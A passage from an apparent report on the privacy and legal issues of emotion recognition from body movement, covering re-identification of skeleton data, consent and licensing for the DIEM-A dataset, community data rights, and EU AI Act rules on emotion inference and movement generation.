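Suzuki and colleagues call skeleton data "privacy-preserving", and it does remove the face, voice and clothing. But they also warn of privacy risks in their ethics statement, and people can be recognised by how they move. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologists James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski, viewers of point-light displays recognised their friends' walks more often than chance.

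In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023), Nair and colleagues trained a model on five minutes of movement from each of more than 50,000 players of a virtual-reality game. Given another 100 seconds of a player's head and hand movements, the model identified the player 94% of the time. A recording without a name can therefore be matched to one with a name. The study doesn't show that a stranger could name the person in an arbitrary clip, because everyone was playing the same game and the model already had a labelled sample from each player.

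DIEM-A's performers may be easier to trace than most people, because professionals often appear in public videos. A skeleton file also contains the performer's bone lengths. Tohoku University puts a country and a performer number in every file name, so anyone who identified a performer in one recording could find all of that performer's other recordings. Some of the scenarios that accompany the recordings are intimate.

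Nishida and Ishiguro made a dataset that pairs DIEM-A movements with written explanations, but withheld it until they could review the performers' consent and the licence. They point out that anyone with the original recordings could in principle link an anonymised skeleton back to its performer.

### Asking where someone is from

A model that interprets movements differently in different cultures needs some information about each person's culture. Asking people is the most respectful way to get it, especially if they can skip the question or give more than one answer. But nationality may be a poor guide to how someone moves, and a detailed questionnaire about upbringing would be out of place in a shop.

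Guessing culture from appearance or movement removes the person's choice and can be illegal. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals by race inferred from biometric data, though it allows developers to label lawfully acquired datasets. Yet *Biometrics* describes an airport system that infers travellers' ethnic origin from features such as their gait, and lists it as high-risk rather than banned. The boundary between race and ethnic origin is unclear, so a system that guesses a user's culture could still fall under the ban, even if its developer calls the category "culture".

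Developers can sometimes use information about origin without requesting it from each user. Suzuki and colleagues used country labels during training but not when their model made predictions. A model that predicts how observers in Spain would label a movement mainly needs information about the observers, although their interpretation may also depend on where they think the person moving is from. Testing whether error rates differ by origin requires this information only from the people in the test, who can volunteer it.

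### Consent, payment and withdrawal

A performer who agrees to be recorded for research on emotion hasn't necessarily agreed to help train software for security cameras. Consent forms could list academic research, medical products, entertainment and policing separately, and let performers refuse any of them. Researchers would store the answers with each recording, so that later users could exclude recordings of performers who had refused their intended use.

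DIEM-A's licence permits only non-commercial academic work and explicitly bars commercial systems, military applications and government systems in public spaces. A principal investigator at an academic or publicly funded institute must sign each application, and Tohoku University reviews it. Users may not share the data, except for small portions in academic publications and presentations.

These terms protect the performers, but they also stop a company from using DIEM-A to make its product work better in Japan and Taiwan. The company may turn instead to films and public videos, where the people on screen have given less meaningful consent. The tennis players whose press conferences Liu and colleagues used agreed to face cameras, but presumably not to have researchers study their nervous gestures. One alternative would be a commercial licence that covers only named uses and only the performers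 who agree to it.

DIEM-A's performers received professional rates for their sessions, but a single fee is poorly suited to data that others may reuse for decades. If a database earns money from commercial licences, the performers should arguably get a share. However, paying performers more for wider permissions can pressure those who need the money, particularly when a foreign team pays far more than local employers. Researchers could pay everyone the same for the session, whatever permissions they give, and divide any later licence income among the performers whose recordings were licensed.

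Withdrawal is harder to carry out than to promise. If a performer withdraws, the database's managers can delete the recordings and ask every licensed user to do the same. DIEM-A's application process would help, since the university knows who has copies. But models already trained on the recordings would still be shaped by them. Retraining the models without those recordings would solve this, and it should be practical for small movement models, since a single graphics processor is enough to train any member of Nishida and Ishiguro's system. A consent form should specify whether withdrawal covers trained models and how long it takes.

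### When a community has a stake

One person's consent may not be enough when the results affect a whole community. If a few dozen villagers let researchers record how they express anger, a model trained on the recordings could later be used on their neighbours, who did not consent.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address this problem for data about Indigenous peoples. Applied to a movement database, they would give a community a say in which emotions researchers study, who may use the recordings and what it gets in return. For example, a community might allow a university to study a ceremonial dance but forbid a games company to animate it.

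Under collective control, leaders may approve a project that some members dislike, or block one that others want, so researchers should still ask each individual for consent. Collective control is also harder to apply to a country than to a village with a recognised council, because nobody can speak for all Taiwanese people about how they express shame.

### What the EU AI Act says about movement

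The AI Act covers most of these issues for the European Union. *Article 3* defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Under the Commission's guidelines on banned practices, a system that infers emotions from body postures or movements uses biometric data, but one that infers them only from written text doesn't. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that the newer draft guidelines also count gait as biometric data.

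Movement data doesn't have to identify anyone uniquely to be biometric under the Act. The guidelines contrast this with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A skeleton can therefore be biometric data under the Act but not under the GDPR. Both laws require biometric data to be personal data, which is one reason it matters whether somebody could trace the performer.

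Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It contains no exception for workers who consent. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* stresses the unequal power between employers and workers, which makes it hard for workers to refuse.

The Commission interprets the ban broadly and the exceptions narrowly:

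- **Covered by the ban:** inferring from gestures that an employee is angry with customers, or that a student is about to become violent. The ban also protects job applicants and volunteers.
- **Outside the ban:** noticing that someone is smiling, detecting a driver's fatigue, or tracking customers' emotions. A supermarket could use cameras to look for suspicious customers, but only if it doesn't track its staff and has sufficient safeguards.
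- **Allowed for training:** role-play for actors or teachers, if the results can't affect their assessment.
- **Too broad for the medical exception:** looking for burnout or depression at work. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices.

The Act doesn't count pain as an emotion. The ban therefore wouldn't cover a system that inferred only a worker's pain from movement, but it probably would cover one that also inferred worry.

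*Recital 44* of the EU AI Act gives lawmakers' reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in education. It says expressions of emotion "vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual", and criticises the systems' limited reliability, specificity and generalisability. It also warns of discrimination and intrusion, and of the imbalance of power in both settings. The technical concerns could weaken if models improved, but the ban makes no exception for accurate models, so a company couldn't escape it by showing that its system worked equally well for employees from every country.

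Other emotion recognition systems, including the police body cameras and systems that watch concert crowds for aggression, are legal but count as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, allow human oversight and examine their data for bias. Under Article 10, the data must also reflect the geographical and behavioural setting where the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. A provider that trained a system on French actors and sold it for use in Poland would have to consider whether those actors' movements were suitable data.

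In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed these duties, which had been due to start in August. The dates now in force are:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk emotion recognition systems | 2 December 2027 |
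| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems on the market before the December 2027 date are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore keep selling an old model with poor cultural coverage for years, although other laws would still apply.

The duty to inform people is already in force, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. But Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* notes that informing people doesn't make an illegal use lawful. For example, an employer couldn't make it lawful to track staff emotions by putting up a sign in the office.

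The amendment also makes it easier to test for unequal errors. Providers and users of more kinds of AI system may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. This doesn't give them general permission to use ethnic origin as an input to the system's predictions.

### New Zealand and Illinois

New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code limits the use of biometrics to infer emotions or ethnicity. The limits have exceptions, but they apply beyond workplaces and schools. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives the code's start date as 3 November 2025.

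Illinois, which has one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States, relies on consent instead. Its 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get a written release before they collect biometric identifiers. The act lists only fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that uses only skeleton data.

### Models that generate expressive movement

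Models can also produce emotional movement, for example in game characters, robots and virtual meeting avatars. Such a model typically takes speech, text or an emotion label and produces a sequence of joint positions or rotations. It learns from the same kind of recordings as a recognition model, so skewed data affects it too.

Generating a movement doesn't require inferring anyone's feelings, so it avoids the complaint that emotion recognition is intrusive. A robot that always bows when it says "thank you" needs no information about the customer's mood. If it first infers from her posture that she is upset, it is also doing emotion recognition.

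Avatars can still add meanings that users don't intend. Sweeping arm movements added to a reserved person's speech could make him look angry to colleagues, and he may not notice because he can't see himself. A setting for nationality might replace one stereotype with another. It would be better to let people preview several styles, adjust the size of the gestures or turn them off. The SICAGE gesture software shows that developers can offer several styles, but users shouldn't have to use the one that matches their nationality.

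Consent also matters more to performers when their recordings can be used to generate movement. A clown whose recordings train a model to generate clowning movements may lose work to it, even if no animation copies a particular take. DIEM-A's ban on commercial systems prevents this use, but a broader licence would need to address it directly, perhaps by letting performers allow recognition research and refuse generation.

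EU law requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, video and audio. Under the 2026 amendment, providers of generators on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marks could help researchers keep generated animations out of training data for recognition models. Otherwise, a model might learn a stereotyped Japanese bow from generated animations, and developers could mistake the repetition for evidence that Japanese people move that way.
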